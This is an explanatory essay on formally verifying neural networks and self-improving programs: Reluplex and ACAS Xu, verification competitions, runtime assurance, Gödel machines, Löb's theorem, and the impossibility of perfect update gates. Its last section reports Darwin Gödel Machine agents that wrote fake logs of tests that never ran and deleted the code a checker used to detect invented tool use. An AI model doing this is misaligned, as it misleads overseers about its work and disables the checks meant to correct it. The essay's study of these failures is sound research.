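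A network takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. The network has 300 units in six layers between its inputs and outputs, and about 13,000 weights in total. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but distances and angles vary continuously, so no number of tests can cover them all.

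Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and built a tool to check them. Under the third property, a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In symbols, this is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{if } v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\; |\theta| \le 0.06,\; \psi \ge 3.10 \text{ and } 1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\\
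&\text{then } y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\, y_{\text{weak right}},\, y_{\text{strong left}},\, y_{\text{strong right}})
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance in feet, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the intruder's direction and heading in radians, the two $v$ are speeds in feet per second, and each $y$ is a score. At these speeds the aircraft would close the gap in under a second. The property therefore rules out one gross error in a small range of situations, and a network that satisfies it could still warn too late.

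The tool looks for a counterexample, an input that meets the conditions in the first line but breaks the rule in the second. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. If the tool proves none exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those no tester would have thought of.

### Why each unit can double the work

The 300 units are *ReLUs* (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. The vault alarm described earlier has two of them, $h_1$ and $h_2$.

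Without ReLUs, each output would be a single linear formula. Linear programming, a standard technique, could then quickly determine whether any input in the range breaks the property. A ReLU follows one linear rule for positive inputs and another for negative ones, so a verifier can treat these as separate cases. Two ReLUs give up to four cases, and 300 give up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Each case is easy to check, but no computer could check that many.

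Katz and colleagues' tool, also called Reluplex, avoids most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a common algorithm for linear programming. It first finds values that satisfy the other equations, even if some ReLUs' outputs are wrong for their inputs, and then repairs those ReLUs. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each ReLU's possible inputs. Once that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, only one case is left. In the experiments, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often determined which case applied to each of the others.

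Reluplex can still be slow, because Katz and colleagues proved that the problem it solves is *NP-complete*. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition might be "A or B or not C".

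The proof shows how to turn any 3-SAT puzzle into a network. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check one condition on three inputs:

$$
y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))
$$

The result is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results for all the conditions, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum can equal the number of conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

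Unlike Rice's theorem, this result limits only how fast a verifier can be, not whether it can answer.

### How bounds can prove a property or leave it open

A verifier can narrow the ranges with little computation by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose the vault's keys can be partly turned, so $a$ and $b$ can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and the alarm rings when the output is above 0.5. As before, $h_1 = \max(0, a+b)$, $h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1)$, and the output is $h_1 - 2h_2$. The owner wants proof that the alarm rings when one key is almost fully turned and the other has hardly moved.

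Let $a$ be between 0.9 and 1, and $b$ between 0 and 0.1:

1. The sum $a+b$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and so is $h_1$.
2. The number $a+b-1$ is between −0.1 and 0.1, so $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.1.
3. The output is at least $0.9 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.7$ and at most $1.1 - 0 = 1.1$.

The output is always above 0.5, so the alarm always rings. A few additions have proved this for infinitely many positions of the keys.

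If the keys can vary more, with $a$ between 0.8 and 1 and $b$ between 0 and 0.2, the same steps put $h_1$ between 0.8 and 1.2, $h_2$ between 0 and 0.2, and the output between 0.4 and 1.2. Since 0.4 is too low to ring the alarm, these bounds don't show whether the property holds, although it does. The lower bound of 0.4 combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which would require $a+b$ to be 0.8 and 1.2 at the same time.

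Splitting $h_2$ into its two cases resolves the question:

- If $a+b$ is at most 1, then $h_2$ is 0 and the output is $a+b$, which is at least 0.8.
- If $a+b$ is at least 1, the output is $(a+b) - 2(a+b-1) = 2 - (a+b)$, which is also at least 0.8.

The verifier doesn't need to split $h_1$, whose input is always positive here, so it has two cases to check instead of four.

If $b$ could go up to 0.6, the intervals would again be inconclusive, but the property would now be false. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.6$, the output is $1.6 - 1.2 = 0.4$, and the alarm stays silent. Loose bounds alone don't distinguish a true property from a false one. In a deep network, the bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer, so the verifier must split more often or spend more time computing tighter bounds.

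### What Reluplex proved

Some of the ten properties apply to nearly all the networks and others to only one, so there were 171 checks. Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on the other five checks. The checks it finished took about ten days of computing. The table gives seven of the properties.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear" score stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
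| 2. In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. With an intruder ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 8 hours |
| 4. With a slower intruder ahead and flying away, the advice is never "clear" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 6. With an intruder far enough away, the advice is "clear" | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
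| 7. With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear" | False for 1 | 11 hours |

The two false properties had different causes. Property 8 was false because the network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had already suggested. The researchers planned to retrain the network, which would mean redoing any proofs about it.

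For property 2, the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may receive advice to keep turning even when the intruder is far away.

Katz and colleagues also tested input stability. They called a network stable at an input if its advice stays the same when each of the input's five numbers changes by at most $\delta$, measured on the network's own input scale. For one input, Reluplex found a change within 0.05 that altered the advice, and proved that none existed within 0.025. For another, it proved stability up to 0.01 in six seconds and up to 0.1 in four hours. Each proof covers only the region around one input. Proving stability for all inputs at once involves comparing two copies of the network, and the researchers managed this only for small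 networks.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time. It monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verification tools compete every year on a shared set of problems. Eleven teams took part in July 2026, up from eight in 2025. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reported the 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported the previous year's in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

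Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The problems included property 6, which had taken 50 hours in 2017, and property 7, which Reluplex hadn't finished. The competition applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, so its set of 186 problems is slightly larger than the 2017 set. The three tools ran on graphics processors, which accounts for some of the improvement.

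Tools can now verify some properties of much larger networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights. The properties concern changes to a photograph that affect anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 of its pixel values.

Size is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The competition also included two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each, which use the same basic design as today's language models. Their makers had used fewer layers to make verification easier. The task was to prove that changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range would not change the classification. The winner proved this for 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs independent confirmation. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers to other problems as wrong. The makers of the transformer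 test had also removed most of the images with known counterexamples, and they warned that the test might not expose faulty verifiers.

In another set of problems, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights uses them to classify the sentence, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The competitors had to verify only the small network. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems, and 662 of the properties were false. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, which may not correspond to any real sentence.

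Verifiers are also software and can have bugs. The competition's organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They marked 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as wrong, and one from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers in the main part of the competition, although its makers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The organisers know the answers to some of the test problems in advance, which helps to catch unsound tools. In the longer term, they want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

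Even a much faster verifier would need a property written as a formula it can check. "Not clear of conflict" can be written as a comparison between the network's five scores, but nobody has written a similar formula for "does not deceive the user".

### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Verification applies to a finished network, and training cannot always guarantee a stable one. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved that for some problems a stable and accurate network exists, but no training method can always produce one.

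They studied problems in scientific computing, such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements. For any whole number $K$ above 2, they showed that there are problems for which all of the following are true:

- No training algorithm can compute a network that is correct to $K$ digits with a probability above one half, even if it makes random choices.
- Some algorithm can achieve $K-1$ digits, but there is no limit to the amount of training data it may need.
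- Some algorithm can achieve $K-2$ digits with a limited amount of data.

The difficulty arises because a computer reads measurements to a limited number of digits. However many digits it reads, it may still be unable to tell apart two problems that need different networks.

How much this matters in practice depends on $K$. Dropping from ten correct digits to eight would rarely be a problem, but dropping from three to one could make an image useless. The theorem also applies only to certain problems. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen gave conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable network, and built some of these networks. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), a paper on medical imaging that discusses their analysis, likewise concludes that such networks can be computed only under some conditions.

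*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) reports a related result for classifiers. If a developer fixes the network's architecture in advance, any training procedure will produce an inaccurate or unstable network for many simple problems, even though accurate, stable networks exist. A buyer therefore can't infer stability from the training method alone and needs evidence about the particular network.

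### A simple controller in reserve

If a network is too large to verify, engineers can verify something simpler that takes over when necessary. This is called *runtime assurance*. Its classic form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it has an unverified main controller, which may be a neural network, and a verified backup. A verified monitor switches to the backup when the system is about to violate its safety limits.

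The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a wall, and the backup can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes $20^2 / (2 \times 5) = 40$ metres. But if the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the network could accelerate between checks. At the car's maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, it would travel another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs about 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the wall is closer than about 43.2 metres. This calculation doesn't require predicting what the network will do, because it assumes the worst case.

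In the traditional design, the backup then stays in control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version that can return control to the neural network and retrain it while the system runs, so that the network makes fewer unsafe choices.

The backup may also be hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof that the backup is safe with checks made during operation. Such a system generally keeps the most recent plan it has confirmed to be safe and can fall back on it at any time. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the method provably prevented collisions even though the neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

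*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using runtime assurance alongside testing and verification, especially when complete verification is infeasible. Runtime assurance works best for machines with measurable limits and a safe fallback. Melo and colleagues' output filter has a similar structure, but measuring the distance to a wall is far easier than judging whether advice will harm someone.

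Even the car's guarantee depends on an assumption about the brakes. On ice, they might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared. Stopping from 20 metres per second would then take 100 metres, so a monitor that switches at 43 metres would switch too late.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed making such assumptions an explicit part of the guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts:

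- A *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings and how they behave.
- A *safety specification* states which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a comparable assurance such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The ACAS Xu proofs use a verifier and some narrow specifications, but no world model. They concern the scores a network outputs, and don't show that an aircraft following the network's advice will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested showing this by combining their method with existing work on safe regions. A full guarantee would also need a model of how both aircraft move and how accurate their sensors are.

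The main objection is that people have to supply the world model and the specification, and the verifier can't check whether either is correct. Property 2 shows how easily experts can write a wrong specification, even for a system with five inputs. That error only made acceptable networks look faulty, but the opposite error would give a dangerous network a valid proof. A wrong world model can do the same, as in the example of the car on an icy road. The problem is much worse for a general-purpose assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers.

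Under the proposal, the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the intended use require. A model for collision avoidance can leave out the passengers' conversations. Where the designers are unsure, they can make the model pessimistic, so that it allows for everything that might happen and more. For the car, they could assume the weakest braking on any road surface. They can also use several models, or assign probabilities to them, and calculate an upper limit on the risk.

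These replies are convincing for cars and aircraft, where engineers can measure the worst case and leave a margin, but much weaker for an assistant that writes to millions of people. A pessimistic model would have to allow for almost anything a reader might do with an answer, so the verifier could approve hardly any answers.

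## The Gödel machine: a proof before every self-change

A proof about a collision-avoidance network covers only one set of weights, so someone has to redo it after every retraining. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that would produce its own proofs. It could rewrite any part of its own code only after proving that the rewrite would be useful. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how a mathematical formula can refer to itself.

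### The parts and the condition for switching

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for improvements. It works from *axioms*, statements that it can use without proving them. The axioms describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, the machine's own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. They also state the goal, which is typically to maximise the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life:

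$$
u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]
$$

Here $t$ is the present time, $T$ is the time when the machine stops running, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $E$ is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

The searcher tries out many small programs that write proofs. These programs can add lines to a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so no invalid step can get in. They can also write a candidate rewrite of the machine's code. The machine switches to that rewrite only if it finds a proof of the following statement:

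$$
u(\text{switch at time } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at time } t_1)
$$

The time $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. At $t_1$, the new code starts running and can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine could earn the most by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a very long set-up phase that earns nothing. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that it is better to stop the set-up and start pressing. The machine doesn't need to calculate the exact utility of either choice, only to prove which is higher.

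### What the optimality claim covers

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction, every switch the machine makes is "globally optimal". This means that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search, even counting the value of any better rewrite the search might find later. The new program is not necessarily the best possible one.

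The claim also depends on the axioms being true, which consistency doesn't guarantee. A false axiom or a badly chosen goal could lead to a valid proof that a dangerous rewrite is useful, just as a wrong world model or specification can undermine guaranteed safe AI.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements, so the machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some artificial environments the machine would never prove any improvement. Only trivial improvements might be provable on a strict reading of Rice's theorem. He replies that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many cases, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

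### Why no practical version has followed

More than twenty years later, nobody has turned the design into a practical system. One reason is how long the proof search could take. The search gives each proof-writing program $w$ a share of the time equal to its probability $P(w)$, which is smaller for longer programs. If $w$ would write the necessary proof in $f$ steps, the search finds it within roughly $f/P(w)$ steps. Schmidhuber calls this an optimal order of complexity because $1/P(w)$ doesn't grow with the difficulty of the task.

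However, $1/P(w)$ can be enormous. If $w$ consists of 30 instructions, each chosen from ten equally likely possibilities, $P(w)$ is $10^{-30}$. Even if $w$ needs only 1,000 steps, the search may need about $10^{33}$ steps. A computer that carries out $10^{18}$ steps per second would take about 30 million years. The machine could speed up its search after finding a suitable proof, but it has to find that proof with the slow search.

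Writing the axioms is also much harder for an agent that does useful work than for one that presses a lever. The designers of a coding agent would have to describe mathematically how people use its code and what makes one version better than another. The proofs might have to cover a large language model, which is far bigger than the networks that Reluplex took days to check. The self-rewriting coding agents in the next case use tests instead of proofs.

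### Löb's theorem and the approval of a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) describes another problem, one that faster computers wouldn't solve. Suppose an agent, A, takes an action only if it can prove in a formal proof system, T, that the action is safe. A is deciding whether to replace itself with B, which follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. A can't check B's future actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. It therefore has to prove, using only T, that any action T proves safe really is safe.

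The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 why this fails. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states his theorem as follows: for any statement φ, if T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ. T can therefore confirm its own reliability only on statements it can already prove.

The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "if T proves S, then φ". It also assumes that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true".

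1. Suppose T proves S. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves S".
2. S and "T proves S" together give φ, so T proves φ.
3. By the assumption, φ is true.
4. T can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, which proves "if T proves S, then φ". That sentence is S, so T has proved S.
5. By steps 1 and 2, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", a system that proved its own reliability about φ would also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove its own reliability about φ. The statement that would justify A in approving B covers every possible action. By Löb's theorem, T could prove that statement only if it could also prove that every action is safe, including driving into a wall.

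The problem may affect even modest improvements. Schmidhuber suggests that a Gödel machine could easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster search is valuable mainly for the rewrites it leads to. To show that those rewrites will be useful, the machine seems to need a proof that whatever it later proves will be true. It could avoid needing that proof if the saved time had another use, such as earning more reward with the existing program.

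### Ways round the obstacle and their costs

Agent A could use a stronger proof system than its successor B, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But if every agent in a series did this, each successor would have a weaker system than the agent before it.

Some simple approaches are too permissive and let an agent put off an important task forever, as Fallenstein and Soares (2014) showed in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. For example, an agent that must press a button someday might prove that tomorrow's version of itself will make sure the button gets pressed, and so decide not to press it today. If every later version reasons the same way, the button never gets pressed.

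Another option is to limit what the system can rewrite. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) finds that the problem is much easier if the successor can only think, while the original agent keeps control of actions. Engineers could similarly keep a fixed proof checker and require every rewrite to come with a proof of one particular property. The system then never has to prove that its own reasoning is reliable, but it can't improve the checker. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every such containment method either restricts the permitted changes, sets no limit on checking time, or gives a less exact guarantee.

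Another option is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this. Such a logic has to drop or weaken one of the assumptions in Löb's argument, such as the rule that if an agent has proved a statement, it can also prove that it has proved it.

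Löb's theorem concerns proof, so it may not apply to an agent that reasons with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents of this kind would have no reason to modify themselves. The simplest result covers an agent that decides in advance how to respond to every possible observation. For any plan that involves self-modification, the agent has another plan that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the two plans are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But no realistic agent can plan for everything in advance, and the result doesn't cover agents that must judge a successor whose decisions they can't predict.

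Demski and colleagues also covered an agent that makes one decision at a time, but only by assuming that it never gets stuck in poorly coordinated choices. For example, an agent might earn $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red button twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red and miss the $10. Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable" to assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

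*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers estimates based on arguments that fall short of proof, and finds it plausible that a method for making such estimates could rely on itself. These estimates are weaker than proofs because new arguments can overturn them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor for a limited period and does not cover what happens afterward.

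### A gate that must accept or reject

Many developers would be satisfied with an automated gate, such as a test suite, a reward model or an AI reviewer, that usually makes the right decision without a proof for each update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any such gate can always be right.

The gate is a function $V(p,q)$, where $p$ is the current program and $q$ is the proposed replacement. It always finishes, and returns 1 to accept $q$ or 0 to reject it. Each program also has a true score, $J$, which measures what the developers care about and may be impossible to compute. Replacing $p$ with $q$ is an improvement if $J(q) > J(p)$. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

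Moser and colleagues proved that no gate can be both, even for a very simple score. Let $J$ be 1 if a program outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let $J$ be 0 if it outputs something else or runs forever. Suppose the current program $p$ always outputs 0, so $J(p) = 0$. Someone then proposes this replacement:

```
program q:
    if V(p, q) = 1:
        output 0
    otherwise:
        output 1
```

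If the gate accepts `q`, then `q` outputs 0 and isn't an improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects `q`, then `q` outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

The argument is nearly the same as Cohen's for virus detectors. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem nearly restates Rice's theorem, because once $p$ is fixed, being better than $p$ is a behavioural property of $q$. Their contribution is to apply these ideas to self-improvement, construct a specific program that defeats the gate, and extend the result to searching for improvements. They claim no new techniques in computability theory. They checked their main theorems with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs.

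The theorem still allows a gate to be either sound or complete. The Gödel machine is sound if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that any gate that relies on proofs in this way misses infinitely many improvements. With the score above, this happens when the old program runs forever but no proof shows that it does. Even if the new program visibly outputs 1, the gate can't confirm that the old one never will.

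### Searching, randomness and secrecy

A developer may need only one improvement from a list of proposals, rather than a verdict on each. Moser and colleagues proved that no search program can always pick one either, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. Suppose the first proposal outputs 0 if the search program selects it and 1 otherwise, and all the other proposals are copies of the current program, which outputs 0. If the search program selects the first proposal, that proposal outputs 0 and is no better than the current program. If it selects another proposal or none, the first outputs 1, so the search program has missed an improvement.

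Letting the gate flip coins doesn't help. Suppose it is wrong at most one third of the time on any given pair of programs. If it flips three coins, an ordinary program can try all eight possible sequences. If the gate accepts the update in six of them, its probability of acceptance is 3/4. The ordinary program could accept whenever this probability is at least 1/2, and it would then always be right, which the first theorem rules out.

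Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to write a program like `q`. But a program that defeats the gate still exists, and an attacker can learn about the gate by observing which proposals it accepts. A gate that changes with experience has the same weakness, because in each state some program defeats it.

The theorems cover only fully automatic procedures, so they don't apply to a gate that consults a person. They don't establish whether a person would make better decisions.

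### When checking everything works

The impossibility results depend on programs that can run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues therefore considered a *bounded score*, $J_T$, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within $T$ steps. They also limited the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A search program can then test every proposal up to the time limit and select the first that scores higher than the current version. It selects a proposal only if it raises the bounded score, and it always finds one if any proposal generated in time would do so.

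For example, suppose there are 50 proposals, and each is limited to one minute to generate and ten minutes to test. Testing the current version also takes up to ten minutes, so the whole search takes at most 50 × 11 + 10 = 560 minutes, or just over nine hours.

The trick that defeated the gate no longer works. To do the opposite of what the search program decides, a proposal has to run the search program, which tests programs for up to $T$ steps each. The proposal can't finish that within $T$ steps, so it gets a bounded score of 0.

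The guarantee is harder to extend to agents that interact with their surroundings. Moser and colleagues require a limited number of actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a limit on the agent's computing time in each round, and exact probabilities for how the environment responds. Even then, the calculation may be impractical, because with ten possible observations in each of 20 rounds, there can be up to $10^{20}$ sequences to consider. Nobody has exact probabilities for an agent that works with people.

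### How accepted updates can make a system worse

Even a gate that is always right about the bounded score can approve a series of harmful updates. Moser and colleagues show this with a system that must solve a set of tasks. Its bounded score is the number of tasks it solves within the time limit, while its true score is the number it eventually solves.

Suppose a system has ten tasks and a limit of one minute for each. Its first version solves all ten, but takes longer than a minute on each. Every update makes the system fast enough on one more task and makes it fail on another.

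| Version | Solved within a minute (bounded score) | Solved later | Not solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| After update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the bounded score rises by one each time. The true score falls by one with each update, but the gate can't detect this because it stops each test after a minute. After five updates, the system solves only half the tasks it could solve at the start.

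Whether this is a decline depends on what users need. If an answer is useless after a minute, the last version is better than the first, because it gives five useful answers instead of none. The example assumes that slow answers are as valuable as fast ones, which may be true of a mathematical proof but not of a warning to a pilot.

A longer test would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for routine updates and occasionally testing again with a longer one. Comparing the latest version with the original would also help, since losing one task between neighbouring versions could look like noise. They leave open how much harm could build up if the system that proposes updates learns when the longer tests happen.

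### How often real updates resemble the worst case

Moser and colleagues don't measure how often this happens or claim that any particular system is broken. A program like `q` has to compute the gate's decision about it and then do the opposite. A bug fix or a reworded prompt would not normally do this, so a gate could in principle be right about every update it receives.

But proposals can easily depend on the gate in weaker ways. An AI system that proposes updates may be able to ask the reviewer questions, read its comments, or learn from its past decisions. It can then get better at producing updates that the reviewer accepts, whether or not they are improvements. Such a system can make the gate accept a bad update even though it never tries, as `q` does, to make the gate reject a good one.

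Developers could prevent this by generating proposals without any feedback from the gate. Moser and colleagues call this a strong restriction, and it would also take away information that helps the system propose better updates. The gate could still make mistakes on difficult programs, but the proposals would no longer adapt to those mistakes.

The ten-task example is closer to ordinary practice because the program doesn't have to contain any information about the gate. The example needs only a time limit and a series of updates that make the program faster by removing its ability to solve harder tasks. A coding agent might propose such updates just because the faster versions pass more tests.

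## Self-rewriting agents judged by tests, and an audit of their changes

Researchers who build self-rewriting agents test each change instead of proving that it helps. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) described a well-known example, a coding agent that edits its own harness. They thought that most changes to an AI system could not in practice be proven beneficial, so they scored each new version on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The weights of the agent's language model never changed.

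### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The first agent consisted of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
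3. The parent edits its own code to make the improvement, which produces a child agent.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then about 50 more if it does well enough. In some runs, the strongest agents go on to 200.
5. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, it discards the child.

The choice of parent is random but weighted. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, an outside analysis of the system's public logs, gives the weight of an agent with score $s$ (from 0 to 1) and $c$ children as:

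$$
w = \frac{1}{1+c} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(s-0.5)}}
$$

An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.1. One that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no children gets about 0.047, so the system picks it nearly half as often. Weak agents can still become parents because some edits help only after later ones are made. The gate in step 5 therefore doesn't require a child to be better than its parent. The system uses scores to pick parents, and the researchers use them to pick the best agent at the end.

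After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. SWE-bench is a set of real problems in open-source Python projects. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and replace particular lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best.

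Some of this progress carried over to conditions that the agents hadn't trained for. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same model. The agents therefore probably hadn't just learned the quirks of one benchmark. But an attacker could make such results misleading by poisoning a benchmark's tasks or tests.

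### Edits that repair seven tasks and break six

A rising best score doesn't mean each version is better than the one before. Rong He found that a typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Even so, a customer who moved from one version to the next could easily lose something that used to work.

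The logs also show that edits fixed the failures that prompted them no more often than they fixed the parent's other failures. The system usually picks the failed task at random, so if the diagnosis helped with that task in particular, the edit should have repaired it more often than the others. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the task that prompted them, while chance alone would predict about 16.

The score could have risen even if edits had no effect on average, because the system makes many edits and builds on the ones that turn out well. In a simulation of that case, the best agent typically reached 51%, almost the same as the real result. The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it shows only that selection alone could explain the rise. In a real run without an archive, where each working agent replaced the last, the best score in 80 rounds was 23.3%.

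### A log of tests that never ran

Sakana AI, which developed the system with university researchers, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that an agent wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed every test, when no test had run. The log then became part of the agent's input, and the agent went on as if its changes had passed. An example in the technical paper lists six successful tests that supposedly took 0.001 seconds in total, and includes an explanation of why such speed is to be expected.

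Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat this as hallucination rather than deliberate deception. The hallucination tended to happen when the model's input was very long, and it misleads anyone who relies on the log just as deliberate deception would.

They then set the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of fixing the problem. The harness wrote a marker whenever a tool really ran. If markers appeared in the model's own text, a checker counted this as invented tool use and lowered the agent's score. One line of agents reached 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool output from the text. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two edits, but it did so by removing the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions, so the checker could no longer detect invented tool use.

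The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they saw more cheating of this kind when the code was visible. They noticed the missing markers because the archive records every code change. A research team can read the changes from a run of 150 rounds, but few companies could keep doing this for agents that rewrite themselves every day.

### Hyperagents and SICA

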